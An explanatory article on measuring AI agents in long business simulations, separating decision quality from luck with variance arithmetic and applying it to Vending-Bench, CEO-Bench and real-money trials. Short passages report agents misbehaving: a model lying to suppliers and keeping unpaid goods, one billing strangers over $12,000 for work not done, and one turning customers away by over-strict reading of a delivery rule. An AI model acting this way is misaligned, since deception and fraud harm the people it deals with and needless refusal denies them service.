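# Separating decision quality from luck in long simulations

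## What a simulated score measures, and where luck enters it

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that uses software tools to work towards a goal over many steps, for example by sending emails, placing orders or moving money. Researchers often test agents by giving them a simulated shop, betting bankroll, share portfolio or car, letting them act for hundreds or thousands of steps, and scoring the result. Nobody loses real money, and a simulated year can pass in hours. But the simulated customers, prices and other drivers behave partly at random, so the final score depends on luck as well as on the agent's decisions, and a reckless agent can outscore a sensible one.

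### Runs, scores and seeds

A run, or episode, is one pass of an agent through a simulation, ending when the simulation finishes or the agent goes bankrupt. The end score is a number recorded at that point, such as final cash. An agent's policy is how it chooses actions across situations, and the policy value is the average end score the policy would reach over all the chance events that could occur. Testers can't observe the policy value directly, so they estimate it by averaging the end scores from a handful of runs.

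Chance gets in from two sides. The simulator draws its random events from a generator that starts from a number, the world seed, and the same seed brings the same world back. The agent adds randomness of its own, because a language model normally samples its answers, and the resulting differences between runs are agent sampling noise. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, separates the two for a tool-using agent in a simulated back office. The method is a grid: eight schedules of random world events, with eight attempts by the same policy at each. The variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) then has two parts:

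total variance = variance between the averages of different worlds + average variance within one world

Sakib defines the luck share as the first part divided by the total. The rest is not pure skill, because the same fault can cause one attempt to fail and leave another unharmed, depending on how the agent responds.

When the luck share is one half, five runs on one seed provide about as much information about the policy value as 1.7 independent runs, according to Sakib's formula. Replaying a seed is also difficult if the simulator hands out random numbers in order, because one extra tool call by the agent changes the draw for every later event. Sakib's simulator avoids this by tying each draw to a particular tool, record and attempt rather than to its place in the sequence.

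The standard error of an average over a few runs is how far it typically lies from the true average. For independent runs, it equals the standard deviation of a single run (the square root of the variance) divided by the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates the number of runs needed for tests that report a success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs 8 runs per agent if the standard deviation is 0.7 points, and 36 if it is 1.5 points.

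### A steady agent and a gambler

Suppose two agents, one steady and one a gambler, manage the same simulated shop. The steady agent ends with close to $10,000 every time. The gambler stakes everything on one early bet, with a 20% chance of ending with $40,000 and otherwise ending with $0. The gambler's policy value is 0.2 × $40,000 + 0.8 × $0 = $8,000, so the steady agent does about $2,000 better on average.

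A tester who ranks the two by mean score will put the gambler first whenever it wins more than a quarter of its runs, because its mean, $40,000 × wins ÷ runs, then exceeds $10,000. The probability of that is 20% after one run. After three runs, one win is enough because it gives a mean of $13,333, and the probability of at least one win is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. After five runs, one win gives a mean of only $8,000, so the gambler needs at least two, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 26.3%.

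| Runs | Wins the gambler needs | Probability that it ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 1 | 49% |
| 5 | 2 | 26% |
| 6 | 2 | 34% |
| 7 | 2 | 42% |
| 9 | 3 | 26% |
| 11 | 3 | 38% |
| 101 | 26 | 9.6% |

So three runs are worse than one, and seven are worse than five, because wins come in whole numbers. With five to seven runs, it takes two wins to beat the steady agent, and each extra run is another chance to get them. With nine runs it takes three wins, so the error drops back. (With four runs, one win gives exactly $10,000, a tie that the steady agent's small fluctuations will break.) These swings in the error shrink as more runs are added, but slowly.

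Over 101 runs, the gambler needs more than 25.25 wins to come out ahead, so at least 26, while its expected number is 20.2. The binomial probabilities of 26 through 101 wins add up to 0.096, so after 101 simulated years the tester still has nearly one chance in ten of preferring the wrong agent. The chance is this high because the standard error is not much smaller than the $2,000 gap the tester is trying to detect. A single gambler run has a standard deviation of $40,000 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = $16,000, which gives a standard error of about $1,590 over 101 runs. It takes 256 runs for the gap to reach two standard errors.

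### Good decisions and good outcomes

One way to separate decision quality from luck is to run the simulation more times. Another is to judge the bet itself, which was a poor choice when it was made, even in the runs where it won.

That way of thinking belongs to decision analysis, the formal practice of making choices under uncertainty. Ronald Howard of Stanford coined the name, according to Stanford MS&E's *Engineering good decisions*, a tribute by former students and colleagues. As a doctoral student, Howard had also invented policy iteration, a method for finding good policies in problems with many steps. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, builds on it. In the textbook *Foundations of Decision Analysis*, Howard and Abbas call the difference between a decision and its outcome the most important distinction in the field. They write, "Good decisions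 never become bad; bad decisions never become good." On this view, decision quality is how good a choice was given what the agent knew when making it, whatever happened afterwards. According to GDRC's *A Lexicon of Decision Making*, a decision may be judged on the decision maker's alternatives, information, values and logic at the time.

*Decision Analysis for the Professional* (McNamee and Celona, 2008) concludes that punishing a good decision for a bad outcome is no more logical than rewarding a bad decision for a good one. It adds that many routine decisions involve little uncertainty, and that a bad result from one of these is fair evidence of a bad choice. This exception matters for simulated businesses, where an agent that forgets to restock its shelves can sell nothing without any bad luck.

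People readily accept the distinction but have trouble applying it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students knew the odds, yet they rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs, the version with the good outcome scored 0.70 higher. Twenty students is a small sample, but a pre-registered replication with 692 online participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the same effect.

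Language models make a similar mistake when they learn from their own history. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in 256 small worlds where an agent chooses between two tools of recorded reliability. Models first wrote a lesson from a previous run. When the better tool had failed by chance, models that read the lesson named the worse tool for the next run 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the lesson came from a success. Six of the eleven models showed this effect, and any effect in the other five was small. Adding a short note on decision quality to the writing instructions cut the rate to 7.5%. Using one instruction for both outcomes, with the option of changing nothing, cut it to 3.1%, though neither remedy met the study's preset standard on every model.

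### Splitting the score

We can express the distinction between decision and outcome exactly in arithmetic. At some step, the simulation is in state *s*, the agent takes action *a*, the state becomes *s′*, and the step adds *r* to the end score. In a test that counts only final cash, *r* is zero until the last step, when it is the whole balance. We also choose a reference policy, which is some fixed way of playing. The value function V(s) is the average score still to come if the reference policy plays on from state *s*. Q(s,a) is the average score still to come if the agent first takes action *a* and the reference policy plays on after that.

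Over one step, the run's prospects change by r + V(s′) − V(s). Add these changes up over the whole run and nearly everything cancels, because the V(s′) of one step is the V(s) of the next. Nothing is still to come after the last step, so what remains is the end score minus the value of the starting state. Adding and subtracting Q(s,a) inside each step then gives

end score − starting value = Σ [Q(s,a) − V(s)] + Σ [r + V(s′) − Q(s,a)]

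where Σ means a sum over all the steps. The first sum belongs to the decisions: each term is what the agent's action was worth compared with letting the reference policy choose. The second sum is luck. Q(s,a) is by definition the average of r + V(s′), so each luck term averages zero, whatever the agent does.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive a slightly different form of this split. They discount later rewards and define *r* as the average reward for an action instead of the reward received. They treat randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player, nature. In their opening example, two people pick lottery numbers and one wins a million dollars. Every ticket had the same expected value, so the difference in their results comes entirely from nature's move.

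In the shop example, if the steady agent's way of playing is the reference, the starting value V is $10,000. The bet has Q = $8,000, so the gambler's decision term is $8,000 − $10,000 = −$2,000, whether the bet wins or loses. If it wins, the luck term is $40,000 − $8,000 = +$32,000, and the two terms add up to the $30,000 by which the run beat the starting value. If it loses, the luck term is −$8,000 and the total is −$10,000. The luck term averages 0.2 × $32,000 − 0.8 × $8,000 = 0. A tester who knew V and Q could rank the two agents correctly after one run, while a tester comparing average scores still had a 10% chance of error after 101 runs.

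Testers of realistic simulations have to estimate V and Q. This is easiest in games like poker, where the odds of every card are known. An estimate built from ordinary runs will miss any disaster that didn't occur in those runs.

If the reference policy that V and Q describe is the agent's own, the decision terms also average zero and reflect only the randomness in the agent's sampling. To compare agents, the tester should use the same reference policy for all of them. Each agent's decision sum then averages exactly the value of its policy minus the value of the reference policy.

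The split also shows how the length of a run affects a test. Luck terms at different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If a shop's daily luck has a standard deviation of $100, its luck over a year has a standard deviation of √365 × $100, or about $1,900. An agent whose decisions are worth an extra $10 a day gains $3,650 over the same year. On those figures, a longer run makes skill easier to see, but much of the literature on agents warns of the opposite. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that runs diverge early and that each later step builds on the divergence, so longer trajectories vary more. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) hypothesises the same for tasks with a pass-or-fail result, partly because a confused agent tends to stay confused. The calculation and the warnings can both be right, because the square-root rule assumes that daily luck stays the same size. In a business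 it usually doesn't, because a lucky first month can pay for more stock, and later luck then acts on a larger sum.

### What the agent could have known

Treating *s* as the full state of the simulation can make luck look like skill. The full state includes things the agent cannot see and, in the extreme, the world seed. Someone who knows the seed knows how the gambler's bet will turn out. In a winning world, Q for the bet is then $40,000, the decision term is +$30,000, and the luck term is zero, so the bet looks like an excellent decision. Pan and Schölkopf show the general case for worlds without randomness: when the state determines everything that follows, the whole difference between the end score and the starting value counts as the agent's doing.

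A fair judge has to average a decision's value over every state the agent could not rule out, weighting each by its probability given what the agent had seen. Suppose a supplier asks a shop agent to pay in advance. On the evidence so far, there is a 70% chance that the supplier is honest and the deal earns $500, and a 30% chance that the supplier is a fraud and the agent loses $1,000. Paying is worth 0.7 × $500 − 0.3 × $1,000 = +$50 on average, while walking away is worth $0. If the supplier then turns out to be a fraud, a judge with access to the simulator's internals would record a $1,000 blunder, even though paying was the better choice given what the agent knew.

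Paying the supplier without checking was the right decision only if the agent's one alternative was not to pay. Suppose the agent could also have run a $20 check that always exposes fraud. Checking first is worth 0.7 × $500 − $20 = $330, while paying without checking is worth $50, so skipping the check was a $280 mistake, whether or not the supplier was honest. Not knowing about a fraud excuses the agent only if it could not have found out at low cost.

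Baron and Hershey distinguish between what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. Outcomes mislead most when the judge already knows everything the decision maker knew, because the result then adds nothing to the judge's evidence about the decision. They become reasonable evidence when the judge knows little about what the decision maker had to go on. Judges of software agents are usually closer to the first case, since a log can hold every message the agent received. But the judge can't tell from the log whether a fact counts as known if the agent read it 3,000 steps ago and has since lost it from its working memory.

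### Better by which standard?

So far we have chosen to measure decisions by the average end score, but most people don't judge decisions in their own lives by the average outcome. Howard's 1968 paper *The Foundations of Decision Analysis*, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), observes that few people would bet next year's salary double or nothing, even at fair odds. Howard accounts for this with a utility curve, which converts money into how much the decision maker values it. In the paper's example, a cautious person values one lottery at $34 and another at $28, although the second has the higher average payout.

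If the gambler's chance of winning rises from 20% to 30%, its average rises to $12,000, and a tester who maximises expected value must rank it above the steady agent. An owner who cannot afford a 70% chance of bankruptcy will prefer the steady agent. If that owner values money by its square root, the steady agent scores √10,000 = 100 and the gambler scores 0.3 × √40,000 = 60, the same as a certain $3,600. The score can still be split into decisions and luck, because V and Q can be averages of utility instead of dollars. But the tester has to choose the utility function, and the ranking depends on that choice.

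A third standard is the soundness of the procedure. Howard and Abbas lean towards it when they make decision quality depend only on the thought and analysis behind the choice. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for transportation leaders, asks whether a decision fits the facts, fits the organisation's values, is practical, and can adapt to new information. It uses the poker term "resulting" for judging a play by how the hand came out. The guide is a little loose in equating the correct play with the one most likely to win, even at 51%, because that holds only when the stakes are even. A play that wins $10 with probability 51% and otherwise loses $100 loses about $44 on average.

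The decision term in the split does not measure how an agent reaches its choices. If one agent makes the 30% bet because it worked out the odds and another makes it because it always bets, their decision terms will be identical in every run while the odds stay at 30%. If the odds fall to 20%, an agent that works them out and wants the highest average will stop betting, and the other will carry on.

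## Vending-Bench: how many runs a year-long simulation needs

Vending-Bench is a real test similar to the invented shop with the steady agent and the gambler. A language model runs a vending machine for months of simulated time, and the testers score it by how much money it has at the end. Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run simulated and real businesses, released the first version in February 2025 and a harder one later that year.

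### The first version and its derailed runs

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 to run a simulated vending machine and charged it a fee of $2 a day. The agent emailed wholesalers, ordered stock, set prices and told a helper program when to refill the machine. Sales depended on price, weekday, season and weather, plus some random noise. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth at the end of the run, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs.

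Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of $2,218. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and a person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. Only three of Sonnet's five runs made money. The worst made no sales and ended at $476. The other unprofitable run must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three profitable ones averaged about $3,375. If one of those three had also failed, Sonnet's average would have fallen by nearly $580. Although o3-mini had a lower average, it made a profit more often, in four runs out of five.

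Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It then treated the business as failed, announced that it was closing, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee kept leaving its account. Every model had runs that broke down in similar ways, and they rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up.

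Nothing unusual happened in the simulated world during such a run. The model made a mistake that it makes in some runs and avoids in others. Agent sampling noise causes the difference between runs, but the tendency to make the mistake belongs to the policy, so it would be wrong to call the run unlucky. A fair average has to include the mistake at its true rate, and five runs give a poor estimate of that rate. If a model derails in 40% of runs, there is an 8% chance that none of its five runs derails and a 9% chance that at least four do.

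### Vending-Bench 2

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent again starts with $500 but has a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is now just the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. These were the top ten on 23 September 2026:

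| Model | Average final balance | ± |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $1,084 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | $787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $1,346 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 |

These scores are well below what a strong human strategy could make in the year, which Andon Labs estimates at roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

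Andon Labs says only that the table shows an average across five runs and does not define the ±. It could be the standard deviation of single runs or the standard error of their average, which for five runs is smaller by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.2. The standard deviation is more likely, because Backlund and Petersson shaded their charts at ±1 standard deviation across five runs, but the newer table may use ± differently.

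How we read the ± affects how confident we can be even about first place, where GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by $4,333. If the ± is a standard deviation, the standard error of that gap is √((1,074² + 2,094²)/5), or about $1,050. The lead is then 4.1 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. If the ± is already a standard error, we don't divide by five, so the standard error of the gap is about $2,350 and the lead is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

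### The number of runs per agent

The number of runs needed to reliably tell two agents apart depends on the true gap between their averages, Δ, and their single-run standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂. If each agent gets *n* runs, the standard error of the measured gap is √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/n).

A test at the 5% significance level declares a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The measured gap will vary around the true one, and a normally distributed quantity has an 80% chance of landing higher than 0.84 standard errors below its average. So to pass the test 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 × √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/n) and solving for *n* gives

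n ≈ 7.84 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²

If the ± is a standard deviation, comparing Claude Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.6 Sol takes 7.84 × (1,181² + 1,338²) / 1,317² = 14.4 runs of each model, which rounds up to 15. If the ± is a standard error, the variances are five times larger, and so is the number of runs.

| Pair | Gap | Runs each if ± is a standard deviation | Runs each if ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
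| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | $4,333 | 3 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol | $1,317 | 15 | 72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 | $572 | 105 | 523 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | $245 | 755 | 3,772 |

With five runs each and a typical spread, two models would have to be about $2,200 apart to pass the test 80% of the time, even on the more favourable reading. Second and tenth place are only $3,800 apart, so most of the order between them is uncertain.

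Picking the better of two agents takes fewer runs than showing that the difference between them is statistically significant. If Opus 4.7 really is $1,317 better than GPT-5.6 Sol and the ± is a standard deviation, five runs each will put them in the right order 95% of the time but produce a statistically significant difference only 38% of the time. If the $245 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is real, five runs each will put them in the wrong order 41% of the time.

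The true gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 may well differ from the measured one, which has a standard error of about $1,075. It could plausibly be anything from $1,900 in favour of Opus 4.7 to $2,400 in favour of Opus 5, so planning 755 runs around the measured gap is a poor choice. It is better to decide beforehand what difference would matter. If differences under $1,000 a year don't matter, 46 runs per model are enough.

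The standard deviations are uncertain too. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation can easily be 0.6 to 2.9 times the figure estimated from five runs, and the number of runs needed is proportional to its square. The formula also underestimates the number needed when its answer is as small as three, because it treats the standard deviations as known.

### The cost of more runs

A day later, Andon Labs ran three newer models six times each. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, with no ± for any of them. A simulated year costs $104 in model fees for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra.

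The top two models are now GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, $1,087 apart. If GPT-6 Sol's scores vary as much as GPT-6 Astra's and the ± is a standard deviation, separating them takes 16 runs of each. At $810 per run for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, that costs $14,624. Running GPT-6 Astra 10 times and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol 33 times gives the same precision for $11,532. On the other reading of the ±, equal numbers of runs would mean 77 of each and about $70,000. Separating Opus 5 from Opus 4.7 with 755 runs each would cost about $720,000, if they cost as much to run as Opus 5.5.

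These sums are small for a large AI company but large for a university group, and it is tempting to conclude too much from a few runs. Andon Labs notes that Grok 4.7 is the first Grok model to beat the newest Claude Opus. If the two models vary as much as their predecessors did, the $1,302 lead is 1.2 standard errors, even on the favourable reading. In four further games, where the three new models ran competing machines at one location, Opus 5.5 finished $164 ahead of Grok 4.7. Competition may require different skills, but chance could explain the reversal just as well.

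### How variance grows with the length of a run

It isn't obvious whether a year is a good length for such a test. If daily luck is independent with standard deviation σ, its total over *T* days has standard deviation σ√T, while a daily advantage of δ adds up to δT. The formula then gives n ≈ 15.7σ² / (δ²T), so making each run twelve times as long cuts the number of runs needed to one-twelfth. Under this independence assumption, one long run is worth as much as several short ones with the same total number of days.

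The calculation changes if an agent reinvests everything, because luck then compounds. Suppose each day's luck multiplies the agent's money by a random factor with a spread of about 2%. The logarithm of the balance is then a sum of daily steps, and its standard deviation after a year is 0.02 × √365 = 0.38. If the median run ends with $10,000, a run one standard deviation above it ends with about $14,650, and one the same distance below ends with about $6,820. The higher balance is 2.1 times the lower, although the two agents may have made equally good decisions.

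Skill also compounds, so a longer run can still help. The next table compares a steady shop with the same figures as before ($100 of daily luck and a $10 daily advantage) to a compounding business, where daily luck is 2% and the better agent's money grows 0.1% faster per day.

| Length of run | Runs per agent, steady shop | Runs per agent, compounding business |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 53 | 211 |
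| 1 year | 5 | 20 |
| 3 years | 2 | 11 |
| 10 years | 1 | 28 |
| 20 years | 1 | 138 |

In the compounding business, making runs longer helps up to about three years and then hurts. After twenty years, a few very lucky runs account for most of the money, so the average of a handful of runs depends on whether it includes one. The geometric mean, which Andon Labs offers as an alternative on its leaderboard, is less sensitive to such runs. The figures for long runs are rough because the formula assumes a distribution closer to a bell curve.

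A single vending machine probably falls between the two columns. Luck compounds while the agent is short of money for stock. Later, shelf space and the number of customers limit sales, so extra cash does little to increase them.

Luck can also persist without compounding. An agent might find a cheap wholesaler in its first week and buy from it all year. If early luck of this kind shifts earnings with a standard deviation of $10 a day, its total effect grows in proportion to the length of the run, as a skill advantage does. Telling apart two agents whose skill differs by $10 a day then takes 16 runs each, whether a run lasts a month or ten years. Derailments have a similar effect, because a model that stops restocking in March loses the sales of every month that follows.

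A tester can check which pattern applies by plotting the spread between runs against the simulated day. Independent luck gives a curve that flattens, persistent luck gives a straight line, and compounding gives a curve that bends upwards.

Finally, occasional bankruptcies can greatly increase the number of runs needed. Suppose 90% of an agent's runs end at around $10,000, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and the other 10% go bankrupt and end at $0. The overall variance is 0.9 × 1,000² + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000² = 9.9 million, so the standard deviation is about $3,150. The bankruptcies therefore multiply the number of runs needed for the same precision by almost ten. But there is a 59% chance that none of the first five runs goes bankrupt, and the tester will then see a standard deviation of about $1,000 and conclude that five runs are enough.

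### Run counts in other agent tests

The same arithmetic applies to tests of agents on large sets of shorter tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (February 2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 software repairs. Each agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, typical of what they measured, detecting a 1-point difference between agents takes 36 runs per agent, while a 2-point difference takes 9.

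They also tried to remove the agents' own randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples its words, to zero. The results varied at least as much as before. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware and the way a server groups requests are enough to change a few words, and the runs then drift apart. A tester of vending agents can't expect a temperature of zero to remove sampling noise either.

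Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied programs that improve an agent by rewriting its instructions or notes and keeping whatever scores best. Results vary both because the same instructions score differently each time they are tested and because the program produces different instructions each time it runs. In nine papers on such programs, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a gap that size takes about 5 runs per method on the least noisy of four benchmarks and 23 on Terminal-Bench, the noisiest. A quarter of the reported leads were 1.2 points or less, and detecting a 1.2-point lead on Terminal-Bench takes 181 runs. Yet of 171 results in those papers, only 6 averaged more than one run of the method, and none came with an estimate of variance. Andon Labs' results, with five runs and an undefined ±, are better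 documented than almost all of these.

These counts all depend on one ratio, the gap divided by the standard deviation of one run. When the two agents vary equally, a gap of two standard deviations takes 4 runs per agent, a gap of one takes 16, and a gap of half a standard deviation takes 63. The ratio differs from test to test. One pass through the software repairs averages 500 separate tasks, so much of the luck cancels within the run. A Vending-Bench run is a single business, and its luck cancels only to the extent that one day's luck is independent of the next.

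A detectable gap may still come from something other than better decisions. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains in their field and found that adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. The added sentence usually helped because of a quirk in the grading, such as credit for only one answer format. After they repaired the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

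Vending-Bench rewards some shortcuts too. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, which Andon Labs had not seen a GPT model do before, and kept goods it had never paid for. Its average result doesn't separate the money gained this way from the money earned by good buying, and a thousand more runs would only make that average more precise. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, responds to this problem by also scoring several aspects of how the agent operates at each site, on the grounds that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

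### Seventy-seven hours with real money

In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, a trial with real customers. Three models each started five businesses that they devised themselves, such as same-day funeral programmes and drawings to order, and all fifteen lost money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and permission to advertise, but not to approach strangers directly.

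| Model | Sales | Average result per business | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 | $95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 | $171 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 | $73 |

The same calculation can be done here with standard deviations computed from the fifteen individual results. Separating GPT-6.2 Astra from Gemini 4 Neon takes 5 businesses per model, which is how many Andon Labs had. Separating GPT-6.2 Astra from Claude Fable 5.2 takes 24 per model, and separating Claude Fable 5.2 from Gemini 4 Neon takes 94. These figures are probably too low, because all fifteen businesses traded in the same few days before Christmas and shared any luck specific to those days.

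The model in first place, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing, and this larger problem would not have been fixed by running more businesses. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned customers away because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours very strictly. An agent that left its money in the bank would have beaten it with a result of $0. Over three days, advertising brings in little revenue, because a new business has had little time to learn which advertisements work or to win repeat customers. A ranking by profit after 77 hours therefore favours the model that spends least, and repeating the trial a hundred times would only confirm that ranking.

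Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial in September, in which seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything, so ranking them by profit would only have compared their spending. One model billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

Three days are long enough to observe conduct like that, which is worth knowing about even without an average, and to get a rough idea of how well the model sells. Claude Fable 5.2 took in $698 in revenue and lost $1,013 overall, so it must have spent about $1,711. Faisal reports that all of its sales came through advertisements and that 1.7% of the people who clicked on one bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same clicks and prices, it would have taken in about $1,640 and almost broken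 even. That estimate is based on only eleven sales, but it is better evidence of the model's ability as a shopkeeper than its second place is.

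## CEO-Bench: one simulated world, three runs and a ranking by the best

New businesses often lose money before they make any, so investment can look like failure in a short trial. *CEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark by Chen, Narasimhan and Liu of Princeton University, gives an agent 500 simulated days to run a software start-up. The agent's score is the cash left at the end. The first version came out in June 2026, and the researchers later revised it with new results.

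The company, NovaMind, sells software subscriptions. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and it goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. Each simulated week, the agent can query the company's databases and write programs that set prices, buy advertising, fund development, add computing capacity and negotiate with large customers. The customers fall into 26 groups. The agent never sees what they are willing to pay or what quality they expect, so it must infer both from cancellations, support tickets and complaints on a simulated social network.

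The company pays its costs immediately but receives subscription revenue only on billing days. Research projects take a random amount of time and improve the product by a random amount, and competitors' launches occasionally raise the quality that customers expect. Claude Fable 5's best run finished with $12.6 million, but by day 30 spending had reduced its cash by about $374,000, to about $626,000, so a test that ended after a month would have recorded a loss.

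The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that the researchers chose fixed rules instead of a language model as referee because they saw a weakness in Vending-Bench, where a simulated supplier can reward an agent for unrealistic promises.

### Three runs each

In the revised results, each of sixteen models had three runs, all on world seed 42. Each model was represented by its run with the most cash, or by its longest-lasting run if all three went bankrupt. The table shows six of the sixteen models. The averages in the last column are this report's own calculations. They count a bankruptcy as $0 and are given as ranges where the researchers' table has no figure for a surviving run.

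| Model | Bankruptcies | Best final cash | Average final cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12,630,078 | $4.2–8.4 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11,313,982 | $3.8 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2,399,209 | $0.8–1.6 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,346 | $0.1–0.4 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,260 | $11,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | $0 | $0 |

The first four models keep their order if we rank them by average, whatever the missing figures are. An owner who can't risk bankruptcy might still prefer Qwen 3.7 Max to GPT-5.6 Sol, although even Qwen's best run lost 63% of the starting money.

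With three runs each, we know very little about how often any of these models goes bankrupt. Claude Fable 5 did so once, which gives an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for its true bankruptcy rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which went bankrupt twice, the interval is 9% to 99%.

Even if one model survives all three runs and another fails all three, the difference isn't statistically significant, because randomly shuffling the six outcomes would separate them that completely 10% of the time. The number of days survived is more informative. Grok 4.20 lasted 36 days on average, which is clearly worse than 500.

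GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt twice, both times around day 190. The published average and spread of its survival times imply that the two bankruptcies happened within about 12 days of each other. Something in the simulated world, such as a competitor's launch, may have caused both, or the model may tend to run out of money at that stage in any world. The researchers would have to run it in a different world to find out.

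### Ranking by the best run

Ranking agents by their best run favours those whose results vary a lot. If an agent's scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, its best score over *n* runs will on average be

μ + c × σ

where c is 0 for one run, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. Suppose one agent averages $5 million with a standard deviation of $1 million, and another averages $4 million with a standard deviation of $3 million. Over three runs, the first agent's best will average about $5.8 million and the second's $6.5 million, so the worse agent will tend to rank first. Over ten runs, the figures are $6.5 million and $8.6 million.

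Ranking agents by their best run becomes less reliable as runs are added, even though extra runs normally improve a comparison. Each run gives the gambler in the invented shop another 20% chance of making $40,000, and it needs only one win to rank above the steady agent, which makes $10,000.

| Runs | Gambler ranks first by average | Gambler ranks first by best run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
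| 3 | 49% | 49% |
| 5 | 26% | 67% |
| 11 | 38% | 91% |
| 101 | 9.6% | almost 100% |

The best run gives some idea of what a model can do. It is also a sensible score if the user can make several attempts and keep the best. A programmer can do this when there are tests to check the code, but the owner of a company can't.

Selecting the best run also affects the description of how the models behaved. The researchers describe GPT-5.6 Sol's strategy from the run that made $11.3 million, in which it gained customers very fast and then wound them down to zero by day 420. If the two bankrupt runs began in the same way, fast growth was a gamble that succeeded in only one of three runs.

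### More worlds or more repeats

Suppose a tester uses W different worlds and runs the agent R times in each. The variance of the average score is then

Var(mean) = σ²_world/W + σ²_agent/(W·R)

where σ²_world and σ²_agent are the between-world and within-world parts of Sakib's total variance. CEO-Bench has W = 1 and R = 3, so the variance is σ²_world + σ²_agent/3. Adding repeats shrinks only the second term. If growing fast works well when the competitor launches late and badly when it launches early, a thousand runs on seed 42 will show only one of those results.

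The next table assumes that both standard deviations are $3 million.

| Worlds | Repeats in each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | $3.5 million |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | $2.4 million |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | $3.0 million |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | $1.1 million |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | $0.8 million |

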